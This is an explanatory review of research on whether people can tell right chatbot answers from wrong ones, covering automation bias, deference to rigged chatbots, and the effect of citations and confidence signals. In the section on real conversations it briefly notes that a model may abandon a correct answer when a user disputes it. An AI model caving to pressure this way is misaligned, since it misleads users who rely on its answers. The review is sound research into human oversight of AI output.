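The discrimination scores are more robust because they compare right answers with wrong ones, regardless of how many there are of each. Nobody appears to have repeated the whole experiment with current models, but there is newer evidence on each half. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reviews tests of models' own confidence and finds discrimination scores mostly between 0.70 and 0.85, much like the older models'. With scores like these, users would still face a hard choice even if they could see the model's confidence. In one of the paper's examples, cutting the error rate from 25% to 5% means discarding more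 than half of the correct answers.

The best recent test of people's judgement comes from *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026). In June 2025, the researchers showed 5,151 US adults who used AI at least monthly a screenshot of a chatbot answering one question, about caring for a snake plant, a physics calculation or the dose of the blood pressure drug labetalol. Each answer had a right and a wrong version. The wrong plant answer advised watering every day, and the wrong drug answer advised starting at 500 mg twice a day instead of the correct 100 mg.

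Participants in Warren's study rated the right answers 3.78 out of 5 for accuracy and the wrong ones 3.63. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a random right answer would be rated higher than a random wrong one about 55% of the time. That is a little lower than Steyvers's 59–60%. However, each of Warren's participants rated only one answer, and some people give higher marks than others, which makes the comparison less clear. Participants did not do clearly better on the physics question, although anyone who remembered that force equals mass times acceleration could have caught the error.

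### Inaccurate medical answers

For *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024), Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues took 150 questions and doctors' replies from HealthTap, an online health service, and had GPT-3 answer the same questions. Four doctors rated the accuracy of the AI answers as "yes", "maybe" or "no". The researchers classed 44% of the AI answers as low accuracy and the rest as high accuracy. In one experiment, 96 people with no medical training each rated ten replies without knowing the source of each.

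| | Doctors' replies | AI, low accuracy | AI, high accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged valid | 81% | 87% | 95% |
| Trustworthiness (1–5) | 3.85 | 4.06 | 4.26 |
| Completeness (1–5) | 3.55 | 3.77 | 4.03 |
| Would follow the advice (1–5) | 3.68 | 3.85 | 4.00 |

People rated the low-accuracy AI answers at least as highly as the doctors' replies, with no significant difference between them. This is less alarming than it sounds because "low accuracy" covers a wide range. An answer that three doctors marked "maybe" and one marked "yes" would fall into the low group, even though nobody had called it wrong. The doctors' replies were also an imperfect benchmark. Other doctors who marked both sets without knowing who had written them found no significant difference in accuracy.

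People trusted high-accuracy AI answers more than low-accuracy ones, but only by 0.20 points. At that difference, a random high-accuracy answer would be trusted more than a random low-accuracy one about 56% of the time. Newer models than GPT-3 would give far fewer bad answers, but that doesn't show that people would be any better at spotting those that remain.

All three kinds of reply averaged 40 to 47 words, so length can't explain why the AI answers did well. Clarity may be part of the reason, since people found both groups of AI answers easier to understand than the doctors' replies, some of which were full of typing errors. The AI could also sound careful while being less helpful. When one patient asked whether lung reduction surgery would cure air trapped under the skin, the doctor said no and explained that the usual cause is a collapsed lung, which needs a drain. GPT-3 said that surgery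 might help but that this was "not guaranteed".

People can often spot AI errors. In *How do Humans Process AI-generated Hallucination Contents* (Zhu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), 27 people looked at pictures for six seconds each and, after each one, read an AI-written sentence about it. Half the sentences were wrong, and participants judged 84% of all the sentences correctly. They could compare each sentence with a picture they had just seen, which someone asking a chatbot about an unfamiliar drug can't do. Recordings of their brain activity showed stronger early responses, associated with attention, to errors they caught than to errors they missed. Some errors apparently never stood out enough to prompt a closer look.

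### Why fluency, length and detail are weak evidence

A cue is good evidence that an answer is right only if it appears more often with right answers than with wrong ones. The odds of being right, after seeing the cue, are

$$\frac{P(\text{right}\mid\text{cue})}{P(\text{wrong}\mid\text{cue})}=\frac{P(\text{right})}{P(\text{wrong})}\times\frac{P(\text{cue}\mid\text{right})}{P(\text{cue}\mid\text{wrong})}$$

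Suppose that people on a gardening forum are right 80% of the time. They give detailed replies 60% of the time when they are right and 20% of the time when they are wrong, because it is hard to write at length about a plant you know nothing about. Out of 100 replies, 48 would be detailed and right, and 4 would be detailed and wrong, so a detailed reply has a 92% chance of being right. Now suppose a chatbot is also right 80% of the time, but gives detailed answers 90% of the time whether it is right or wrong. Its detailed answers still have only an 80% chance of being right. A reader who trusts them as much as detailed forum replies will be overconfident by 12 points.

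Steyvers's experiment shows how an LLM can give as much detail for a wrong answer as for a right one. The researchers first recorded the model's chosen answer and then asked it to explain that answer, so its explanation supported the answer whether or not it was correct. They suggest that something similar may happen in ordinary use, because a model that has already written an answer tends to continue with text that fits it. Training on human ratings may add to the problem, since raters tend to prefer long, detailed explanations.

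Adding detail can make an answer less likely to be entirely correct. If each statement has a 98% chance of being right and errors are independent, an answer with three statements is fully correct 94% of the time, and one with ten statements 82% of the time. The longer answer gives readers more to check, but this helps only if they check it.

Careful evaluators also rely on appearance. In *Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025), people assessed answers from several LLMs over three rounds, using separate criteria such as correctness, relevance and consistency. They often confused these criteria with one another, and relied more on surface features as the tasks became denser.

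*AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* (2026) reports that students catch false facts and nonexistent references, which they can look up, but miss flawed reasoning in subjects they don't know. Errors are therefore hardest for them to spot in the subjects where they most need help.

### What people expect AI to find hard

People who can't judge an answer from its text could still consider whether AI usually gets that kind of question right. But they tend to judge which questions are hard for AI based on their experience with other people.

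MIT's *Large language models don't behave like people* describes research by Keyon Vafa, Ashesh Rambachan and Sendhil Mullainathan on how people infer what else an LLM can do from what they have seen it do, just as they would expect a friend who is fussy about grammar to be good at constructing sentences. These inferences can be wrong because an LLM's abilities are so uneven. Other researchers have found that people judge an AI system to be less accurate overall if it fails on an "easy" task than if it fails on a "hard" one, but the failure may reveal little about how it performs on other kinds of task.

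Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, tested whether an AI tool's errors on easy or hard tasks affect people's use of it. They showed 577 US adults ten attempts by the tool to draw a diagram from a written description. One, three or five attempts failed, depending on the group, and the failures were on either the simplest or the most complex diagrams. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of $0.50 for each success. The auction rules made it best to bid what the chance was worth to them.

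People who had seen one failure bid $0.27 on average, compared with $0.24 after three failures and $0.21 after five. If the tool kept succeeding at the same rate, the chance to use it would be worth $0.45, $0.35 and $0.25, respectively. Bids fell by 6 cents between the first and last groups, while the value fell by 20 cents. The comparison is rough because participants also had to write the descriptions themselves and may have doubted that they could.

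Whether the tool had failed on easy diagrams ($0.23) or hard ones ($0.25) made no significant difference to the bids. Anthis and colleagues had expected easy failures to put people off more. They suggest that predictability may matter more than whether a machine fails in the same places as a person. A calculator is far better than people at arithmetic and can do nothing else, but people accept this because its limits are clear. The failures in the experiment were also easy to understand, since they all fell at one end of the difficulty scale. A chatbot's limits are much harder to identify. The tests also compared average bids, which can't show whether people learned which diagrams to avoid.

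### Does noticing errors change how people judge answers?

Most users know that chatbots make mistakes. In a May 2025 survey of 1,000 US adults who used AI at least monthly, Warren and colleagues found that 81% had noticed at least one inaccurate answer in the past 30 days. In the same survey, 45% were quite or extremely confident in their ability to judge accuracy, and only 5% were not at all confident. Participants in Warren's later experiment, who came from the same online panel, could barely tell right answers from wrong ones. But they weren't allowed to look anything up, and some people in the survey may have been rating how well they could judge answers after checking them.

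Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, surveyed 192 people online, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, with open questions about their encounters with hallucinations. Among those who used LLMs, 68% said they had encountered one. When asked how this affected their trust, 49% reported no change, 20% a small loss and 31% a large loss. The researchers recruited participants through a university's channels, LinkedIn and e-mail, so the percentages may not apply to other users.

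Someone who already expected a mistake in every ten answers has no reason to change their mind after seeing one, so an unchanged level of trust isn't necessarily a failure to learn. Other respondents clearly hadn't expected any mistakes. A few seem to have lost trust during the survey, after seeing an example of a hallucination. One said that every answer AI had ever given now made them feel insecure.

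Some participants said they trusted AI less when more was at stake. One trusted it "100%" when it was fine to be wrong, and 70–80% when the answer had to be correct. This is a sensible rule for deciding when to check an answer, but it is mistaken as a belief about accuracy, because a chatbot doesn't become more reliable when the answer matters less. Warren's experiment shows why this general caution has limited value. People rated the medical answers as less accurate than the others, but there was no sign that they became better at telling the right dose from the wrong one.

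People can miss an error in an AI answer because they don't doubt it, doubt it but don't check, or check and still don't find the error. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews research relevant to chatbots that speak for a company, hospital or employer. It separates scepticism (realising that an answer may need checking) and verification (checking it) from reliance (following it). All 18 studies in the review's main table looked at reliance, six looked at verification and only two looked at scepticism. The research therefore rarely shows whether people who followed a wrong answer had any doubts about it.

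There is also little direct evidence on whether a trusted organisation's name makes users less watchful, because few studies have tested chatbots that carry one in real settings. One study in the review, by Cabrera and colleagues, suggests that people can learn to judge AI better. People who read descriptions of where an AI system tends to fail became better at catching its errors on three kinds of task.

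### What users question in real conversations

Being asked to judge an answer in an experiment may prompt doubts that people wouldn't otherwise have. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, looked instead at how users replied to chatbots' answers in 489,283 exchanges. The exchanges came from two collections, one of publicly shared chats and one of chats that users had agreed to share with researchers. An AI model sorted the replies by whether they accepted the answer, checked it ("What is your source?") or challenged it by pointing out an error.

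Users checked or challenged what the AI said in 28.7% of the 368,644 cases where they replied to a claim or recommendation that could be checked. This is more than one might expect from people who can hardly tell right answers from wrong ones, but the rate varied widely between conversations. Among conversations with at least five such replies, the most sceptical tenth questioned 71% or more of the answers. These highly sceptical conversations were most common in technical help and least common in writing, probably because users can run code and see it fail, whereas a false sentence in an essay produces no visible error.

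The wording of an answer was a weak predictor of the user's reaction. A statistical model that used only features of the answers, such as expressions of doubt or appeals to experts, predicted users' reactions with an AUC of 0.55. Predictions based on the topic, the type of request and the stage of the conversation were slightly better, with an AUC of 0.59.

The chatbots also gave users little to check. About 32% of the answers appealed to research, reports, experts or another authority, while 1.3% contained a written-out web address. The software that detected these appeals was often wrong, and the saved records may lack some links that users saw, so the real gap between the two figures is probably smaller.

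Biswas and Lin did not test whether the answers were correct, so their study can't show whether users questioned the incorrect ones. The 28.7% also leaves out anyone who looked something up in another window or gave up and left. Users who ask a chatbot whether it is sure are asking the source that may have made the mistake. *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* notes that a model may also drop a correct answer because the user has disputed it.

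### Why feedback is scarce

People react strongly when they find out that an answer was wrong. In Warren's experiment, participants rated the chatbot and then learned from the researchers whether its answer was correct. Among those whose screenshot included a sign of the AI's confidence, trust fell by 1.42 points on the five-point scale if the answer was wrong and rose by 0.45 if it was right. Anthis's participants also saw which diagrams had failed. In both studies, the researchers revealed the errors, which chatbot users usually have to find for themselves.

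When users don't check a wrong answer, they learn nothing from the error or, worse, count the answer as correct. For example, someone might ask a chatbot 100 questions and get 10 wrong answers. They immediately notice two because they are so odd, then look up one in ten of the other answers, which on average uncovers about one more error. Having found three errors, they conclude that the chatbot is right 97% of the time, when the true figure is 90%. One of Ryser's participants recognized this problem: "I haven't noticed them, but I can't rule out being affected."

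People don't always learn from the consequences that an answer was wrong. A rash may clear up despite useless advice, and a false date in a report may go unnoticed for years. When something does go wrong, it may happen so much later that the user doesn't connect it with the chatbot.

People who check mainly the answers that look suspicious also tend to learn from a biased sample. They find that many of these answers are wrong, which seems to confirm that they can spot errors by eye, but they don't find out how many of the convincing answers were wrong too.

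Better models make fewer errors, so users have fewer chances to learn from them. If only 2% of answers were wrong and the same user caught the same share of errors, they would notice an error about once in every 180 answers.

Users could get a fairer estimate of a chatbot's accuracy by checking a few answers at random, including ones that look fine. They could also ask about things they already know, which would put them in the same position as Zhu's participants, who had seen the picture. But accuracy varies by subject, so they would need to sample the kinds of questions they rely on the chatbot for.

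## Why do people follow wrong AI answers?

People sometimes follow a wrong AI answer because they can't see what is wrong with it, but they also follow wrong answers to puzzles that many of them could have solved alone. In three experiments, researchers secretly made a chatbot give some wrong answers, and people who consulted it followed those answers 73% of the time. This is partly because following a source that is usually right is sensible, and often works better than second-guessing it. It works badly when a mistake would do serious harm, or when the mistakes cluster in subjects that the user doesn't know to check.

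### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated system instead of looking for and weighing other evidence. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, traces the idea to aviation research and says researchers later found the same bias in doctors who use decision software.

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. In a commission error, someone acts on wrong advice, as when a doctor withholds a safe drug because of a false alarm. In an omission error, someone misses a problem because the system didn't flag it. The crew of the Royal Majesty made an omission error when they didn't notice that their ship had drifted off course.

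In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (2017), Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues measured both errors. They asked 120 medical students near the end of their degrees to prescribe for nine fictional patients. Each patient's list of medicines included one that was dangerous for them. The prescribing software gave no alerts for three patients, flagged the dangerous medicine for another three, and missed it for the last three, flagging a safe one instead.

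| | No alerts | Correct alerts | Wrong alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed the dangerous medicine | 49.1% | 8.3% | 77.8% |
| Left out a safe medicine | 7.4% | 5.3% | 64.3% |

The students did better with no alerts than with wrong ones, even though the researchers had warned them that alerts were occasionally wrong and had told them to always check them against a drug reference built into the software. Knowing that a system can fail is evidently not enough to make people check it.

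Parasuraman and Manzey, in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), attribute such errors to a lack of attention. They argue that automation bias overlaps with complacency, the failure to monitor a machine, though researchers had usually treated the two separately. A person with several jobs to do gives less attention to the one the machine seems to be handling, and so doesn't collect the information that would reveal a fault. People may also look at this information without taking it in. Lyell and colleagues cite experiments in which some people followed wrong advice even after viewing everything they needed to reject it.

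Lyell's own results only partly fit this account. Interruptions and longer lists of medicines should have left the students with less attention, but neither significantly affected their errors. The students may have had enough attention but not used it, because they expected the alerts to be right.

Experience partly protects people from following wrong AI answers. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms (breast X-rays) with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the system a good reputation, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. A wrong suggestion cut the share of mammograms rated correctly from 79.7% to 19.8% among the least experienced radiologists, and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced.

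### From alerts to answers

A doctor who uses a prescribing alert every day can learn where it fails because it does only one job, whereas a chatbot answers questions on almost anything. In Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026), the researcher Steven Shaw points out that a human expert knows one field and isn't always available. A chatbot is always available, and its answers contain little doubt and few warnings that a subject is outside its area. People can therefore ask it any question, including those they would once have worked out for themselves.

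Omissions are also harder to identify in a chatbot's answer than in an alarm system. When an alarm fails to sound, an investigator can later say exactly what it should have detected, but a reader who doesn't know the subject has no list to compare the chatbot's answer with. Google's health summaries, for example, earned only about a fifth of the points that doctors had assigned for completeness. Someone who reads only the summary may never learn about a drug interaction or a warning sign.

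Fluent prose might make automation bias worse by sounding more certain than it should. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls this plausible but found no study that had tested it directly. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested something similar in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* They gave some people a single line with the LLM's chosen answer and let others discuss the question with the LLM. The discussions changed people's answers substantially more often, but they contained reasons as well as fluent sentences, so the study doesn't show how much of the effect came from fluency.

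People defer more to an AI system when its output is harder to verify, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education. An alert about two drugs, for example, is easier to check than several paragraphs of advice.

### A chatbot set to be right or wrong

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three preregistered experiments that used puzzles from the Cognitive Reflection Test. Each puzzle has a wrong answer that comes to mind quickly and a right answer that takes some thought. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

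Participants solved seven puzzles. Some could use a chatbot, a version of GPT-4o built into the survey, as much as they liked. Hidden instructions made it randomly give either the right answer or the tempting wrong answer to each puzzle, always with a short explanation.

The first experiment compared 238 people who had the chatbot with 121 who didn't. In the second, with 485 people, some had only 30 seconds for each puzzle. In the third, with 450, some earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer and learned immediately whether it was correct. A small online repeat of the first experiment brought the total to 1,372 people.

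| Share of puzzles solved | No chatbot | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Second, no time limit | 46.9% | 80.0% | 20.4% |
| Second, 30 seconds | 32.6% | 71.3% | 12.1% |
| Third, no bonus or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Third, bonus and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

For the second experiment, the chatbot columns cover only people who consulted the chatbot at least twice. The other rows include people who ignored it, which is one reason the gaps in those rows are smaller.

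In the first experiment, people consulted the chatbot on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. The 79.8% figure overstates the chatbot's influence, because its wrong answers were the ones people tend to reach by themselves. The fall in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure of the harm. People consulted the chatbot on 52.8% of the puzzles it got wrong, so if it affected only those who consulted it, its wrong answers lowered their accuracy by about 27 percentage points (14.3 ÷ 0.528).

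The chatbot also made people more confident. People who had it were on average 77.0% confident in their answers, compared with 65.3% for those without it, even though about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong. They solved slightly more puzzles, about 51% compared with 45.8%, but their confidence rose about twice as much as their accuracy. People who happened to receive more wrong answers were not significantly less confident.

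Time pressure made people worse at the puzzles with or without the chatbot, but it didn't reliably change how selectively they followed the chatbot's answers. When the chatbot was right, people using it with a 30-second limit solved more puzzles than people working alone with no limit.

Bonuses and feedback helped more. With them, people rejected 42.3% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% without, and followed slightly more of its right ones. However, people also became much better at solving puzzles alone, so bad advice could lower their accuracy more. Compared with having no chatbot, accuracy when the chatbot was wrong was 28% lower without bonuses and feedback and 29% lower with them. This comparison is rough because each person solved only one puzzle without the chatbot.

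Shaw and Nave call adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny "cognitive surrender". They contrast it with using a calculator, where a person delegates one step but still directs the reasoning. When people consulted the chatbot about a puzzle and it was wrong, they followed its answer 73.2% of the time. They rejected the answer and solved the puzzle correctly 19.7% of the time, and rejected it but still got the puzzle wrong 7.1% of the time.

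Calling this "surrender" implies that people accepted the chatbot's answer without thinking, which these figures can't show. Someone might work through a puzzle, reach the tempting wrong answer and then see the chatbot agree. Someone else might weigh the chatbot's explanation and find it convincing. Both would count as having surrendered, though both had thought about it. The term does have some indirect support, because people who enjoy effortful thinking and those who scored higher on a reasoning test were less affected by wrong answers. People who said they trusted AI were more affected.

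### Feedback, money and "I don't know"

Shaw and Nave combined bonuses with feedback, so they can't say which of the two helped. Other researchers have varied each separately, and feedback appears to matter more.

Jones and colleagues asked people difficult two-choice questions, mostly about physics, probability and general facts, and then had them discuss five of them with an LLM. The researchers told the LLM to argue for the right answer every time, half the time or never. When people learned the correct answer after each discussion, they came to rely on the always-right LLM 67% of the time and the always-wrong one 21% of the time. Without feedback, the always-wrong LLM persuaded people 48% of the time, and the always-right one was no more persuasive.

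People in these experiments mostly relied on the LLM from the start and withdrew their trust only after seeing evidence that it was wrong. They had little knowledge to check its answers against. In a trial run, students got 47% of the questions right, about what they would have got by tossing a coin. Jones and colleagues note that people in some earlier research learned to discount a poor human adviser without feedback, for example when the adviser's guesses were much worse than their own. Chatbot users who know a subject may be able to do the same, but they are less likely to need the chatbot.

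*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments in which 3,132 people answered questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a turtle in an animated film. They could always reply "I don't know". The researchers chose questions that their LLM nearly always got wrong. They also varied the financial incentives. In one experiment, some people gained 10 cents for each right answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one.

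| | No AI | AI available | No AI, money at stake | AI available, money at stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Said "I don't know" | 17% | 1% | 21% | 2% |
| Answered correctly | 28% | 10% | 33% | 17% |
| Average confidence | 29.6 | 75.9 | 37.7 | 73.5 |

With money at stake, people asked the AI about slightly fewer of the six questions (4.93 instead of 5.44) and got more answers right, but they were hardly more willing to say they didn't know. In the next experiment, reminding people of the money before every question raised the share of "I don't know" replies from 2% to 8% among those with AI, still far below the 41% among those without it.

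The advice affected people even when they hadn't asked for it. In the last experiment, the AI's answer appeared automatically, like an AI summary above search results, and "I don't know" replies fell from 35% to 1%. Wrong advice can therefore do harm even when a person has no opinion, by giving them a mistaken belief about a question they would otherwise have left open.

### Doctors given faulty advice

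*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations as well as ordinary medical references. For half the doctors, the researchers had inserted serious errors into the recommendations for three of the cases. About 70% of the participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

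Doctors given the original recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given the altered set scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second. These averages include the three cases with sound advice. If the errors affected only the cases that contained them, scores in those cases fell by about 28 points.

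The trial had no group without ChatGPT, so it can't show whether faulty advice was worse than none. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which wrong AI recommendations reduced accuracy significantly below what the professionals achieved alone. Changes to the software may help. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a later trial in which doctors scored higher when they saw an accuracy rating next to each recommendation.

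In a clinic, doctors can also question and examine the patient, which may make them less dependent on the AI. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial of a chatbot called PreA in real consultations. The researchers could not tell the clinical notes of doctors who had its help from those of doctors who didn't, and found no significant differences in diagnosis, tests or treatment. They regard this as compelling evidence that doctors did not simply copy the chatbot, but copying would also produce similar notes if PreA mostly suggested what the doctors would have written anyway. We also learn little from the trial about what doctors do when the chatbot is wrong.

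### When following the AI is the better policy

In all these studies except the PreA trial, the researchers made the AI much worse than participants had reason to expect, which weakens the studies as evidence of poor judgement. Marcoccia and colleagues argue that their results can't reflect sensible delegation because the advice was usually wrong, but participants didn't know that. When the researchers put the same film questions to GPT-5.5 and two other leading models, all three failed the hardest question but were often right on the others, so it was reasonable to expect the AI to know the answer.

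Shaw and Nave accept that deferring to a better source can be the best choice. The calculation depends on how well a person can pick out the errors. Suppose an AI is right with probability $a$. A user who checks its answers catches a share $d$ of the wrong ones, but also rejects a share $f$ of the right ones by mistake. If the user corrects every error they catch, and ends up with a wrong answer whenever they reject a right one, their accuracy is

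$$a(1-f)+(1-a)d$$

A user's accuracy after checking is the share of answers that were right and kept, plus the share that were wrong and fixed. For a user who catches and fixes half of the AI's errors but wrongly rejects 5% of its right answers, checking raises accuracy from 50% to 72.5% when the AI is right half the time. If the AI is right 95% of the time, the same checking lowers accuracy from 95% to 92.75%, because the user spoils 4.75 right answers in every hundred and fixes only 2.5 wrong ones.

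Checking improves accuracy only if

$$a<\frac{d}{d+f}$$

This user would get more answers right by accepting everything the chatbot says once its accuracy passes a limit of about 91%. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, people who consulted the chatbot on puzzles rejected 20.2% of its wrong answers and 7.3% of its right ones. Those rates put their limit at 73% or lower, since some of those who rejected a wrong answer didn't find the right one. Bonuses and feedback raised the limit to about 84% at most.

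Some evidence for this comes from outside the laboratory puzzles. A 2026 essay in *JAMA*, as described by Medical Economics, argues that where AI alone consistently outperforms people alone, it also outperforms people working with AI. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) found that teams answering questions with AI help lost more by rejecting right AI answers than by accepting wrong ones. They missed 3.9% of their chances to adopt a right AI answer, but gave up a right answer of their own for a wrong AI one 1.7% of the time. Strong teams tended to reject AI answers too often, while weak teams tended to accept them too often.

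The result depends heavily on how the user checks. The formula describes someone who judges an answer without looking anything up and replaces it with their own. A user who looks up doubtful answers in a good reference should not replace a right answer with a wrong one. They lose a few minutes, find that the AI was right and keep its answer. In that case $f$ is zero, and catching half of the errors raises the accuracy of the better AI from 95% to 97.5%. The argument for deference is therefore a strong reason not to overrule a good AI on a hunch, but a weak reason not to look things up.

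### Rare errors, high stakes and lost skill

The formula also treats the AI as equally reliable on every question. The chatbot in the earlier example is right about common medicines 98% of the time and about rare drug interactions 60% of the time, and four in five questions are about common medicines. A user who never checks gets 90.4% of answers right. If a user who checks catches half of the errors but wrongly rejects 5% of the right answers, checking everything raises accuracy only to 90.7%, while checking only the answers about rare interactions raises it to 93.8%. Most of the benefit comes from knowing which answers to check, which is difficult for people who know little about the subject.

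Some mistakes are worse than others. Wrongly rejecting a safe dose may lead to a phone call to a pharmacist, while accepting a dangerous one may put someone in hospital. When an AI is right 95% of the time, people who judge its answers by eye reject 1.9 right answers for every wrong one they catch. Judging by eye is still worthwhile if following a wrong answer does more than 1.9 times as much harm as rejecting a right one, which could easily be true for medicines but isn't for a quiz question.

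People probably also catch a smaller share of an AI's errors as it improves. If Parasuraman and Manzey are right, people pay less attention to a machine that seems to be doing well. Suppose one chatbot is right 80% of the time and its users catch half of its errors, while another is right 98% of the time and its users catch only a tenth. Users of the first would miss 10 errors per hundred answers, and users of the second would miss 1.8. The second group is much better off, even though they miss nearly every error, but a single missed error can still do serious harm if it is a dangerous dose.

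People who rarely work without AI may also get worse at working without it. Shaw and Nave cite a colonoscopy study by Budzyń and colleagues as evidence that doctors who repeatedly defer to AI can get worse at finding problems on their own. The study was observational, so something else may have caused the decline. But losing skill would weaken the case for deferring to AI, because users who can no longer solve a problem alone also catch fewer of the AI's errors. Wharton Executive Education adds that the loss is invisible until someone needs the skill, such as when a client asks a question in a meeting and there is no AI to consult.

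## Do citations and confidence signals help?

Developers try to help people decide which AI answers to check by adding links, coloured highlighting and expressions of doubt. These features help only if they raise trust in right answers more than in wrong ones. In experiments, links and highlighting have changed how much people trust AI answers, but have shown little sign of helping people tell right answers from wrong ones. Passages from the original source seem more useful, although reading them takes time and people still reject some right answers.

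### Links, highlighting and other users' ratings

*Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) tested several of these features on 4,927 US adults in March and April 2024. The study used Google's AI answers to nine questions, such as whether gun control affects crime and how often adults need vaccines. One group saw the plain AI answers. Another saw the same text laid out as an ordinary search result and read that AI had not created it. The other four groups each saw the AI answers with one added feature. Participants rated each answer from 1 to 7 on five qualities, including accuracy and completeness, and the trust score was the average of these ratings.

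| Change | Effect on trust | Effect on willingness to share |
|---|---|---|
| **Compared with the plain AI answer** | | |
| Shown as an ordinary search result | +0.04 | +0.14 |
| Links added | +0.09 | +0.12 |
| Highlighting added | −0.16 | −0.18 |
| Other users' ratings added | +0.02 | +0.02 |
| Explanation of AI search added | −0.01 | +0.01 |
| **Compared with another version of the feature** | | |
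| One bad link instead of all good links | −0.02 | −0.01 |
| Only doubtful statements highlighted, instead of doubtful and supported ones | −0.34 | −0.49 |
| Low user ratings instead of high ones | −0.21 | −0.29 |

The AI label made very little difference to trust. Li and Aral call the 0.04-point gap significant, but their main analysis treats each person's nine ratings as if they came from nine people, which makes chance differences look more convincing. When they randomly reshuffled participants among the groups 500 times, 27% of the reshuffles produced a gap at least this large. The gap in willingness to share passed this test, as did the effects of links and highlighting.

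Links raised trust only slightly. A random person who saw links would trust an answer more than a random person who didn't about 52% of the time. To test whether link quality mattered, the researchers sometimes replaced one good link with a broken or irrelevant one. Trust hardly changed, though the results don't rule out a drop of about 0.05 points, roughly half of what the links had added. People who saw links spent about six seconds longer on each page but showed no sign of noticing the bad ones.

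The text of these answers stayed the same, so a bad link didn't mean the answer was wrong. Google's answer on how governments fight inflation was a harder test because it contained a mistake. It listed higher spending and tax cuts, which are remedies for deflation (falling prices), and cited an article called "7 Ways Governments Fight Deflation". Adding links still significantly raised trust in this answer.

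Green highlighting marked statements for which Google had supposedly found similar content online, and orange marked statements for which it had found conflicting content or none. Li and Aral conclude that highlighting lowers trust whether it signals high or low confidence, but no group saw green alone. Some answers had both colours and others had only orange. If between a third and a half of the answers had only orange, the published effects imply that using both colours changed trust by between −0.04 and +0.01 points. Nearly all the loss of trust would then come from the orange-only answers.

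That loss may have been reasonable, because the researchers had highlighted in orange claims they knew other web pages contradicted. But participants rated whole answers, and nobody scored the marked statements for accuracy, so the experiment can't show whether highlighting made trust match accuracy better. People who saw highlighting also spent five seconds less on each page, perhaps because they looked at the colours instead of reading closely.

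Made-up ratings from other users changed trust more than links did. Each answer came with a random figure, either 65–95% or 5–35%, for the share of users who had found such answers helpful. High figures raised trust by about 0.1 points and low ones lowered it by a similar amount, so the average effect was only +0.02. A real helpfulness score would contain some information, but if most users can't spot errors, it may mainly reflect how good answers sound.

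College graduates, people with experience in technology jobs, frequent AI users and Republicans trusted the AI answers more than others. Links had a larger effect on people without a degree, people outside technology and Democrats. The effect of links didn't vary significantly with how often people used AI, so experience with chatbots apparently didn't make them more cautious about links. An explanation of how AI search works, including its strengths and weaknesses, had no effect on average, but it increased trust among people who had never used generative AI.

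### Relevant and random citations

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) let 303 people ask ChatGPT ten questions each, on any subject. Different groups got answers with no citations, one or five. For some participants, the citations were relevant web pages, which the researchers found by putting the finished answer into Google. For others, they were pages that belonged to other people's questions. Trust averaged 7.7 out of 10 without citations, 8.1 with one and 8.2 with five.

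Ding and colleagues conclude that even random citations raise trust, but their evidence is weak. After adjusting for age, politics and similar factors, they found that answers with relevant citations scored 0.39 points higher on trust than answers with none. Answers with random citations scored 0.27 points lower than those with relevant ones, so only about 0.13 points higher than those with none. The paper reports no direct test of this 0.13-point difference, which is small enough for chance to explain.

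Few participants could have known whether their citations were relevant. Each citation appeared as a number until someone moved the mouse over it to see the web address, which people did for 193 of 1,976 answers (9.8%). If random citations reduced trust only when people checked them, ratings of those answers would have had to fall by about 2.7 points to produce the overall gap of 0.27 between relevant and random citations. But the answers whose random citations people checked still averaged 7.55, less than a point below the average for all cited answers. Most of the gap must therefore have another cause, possibly chance.

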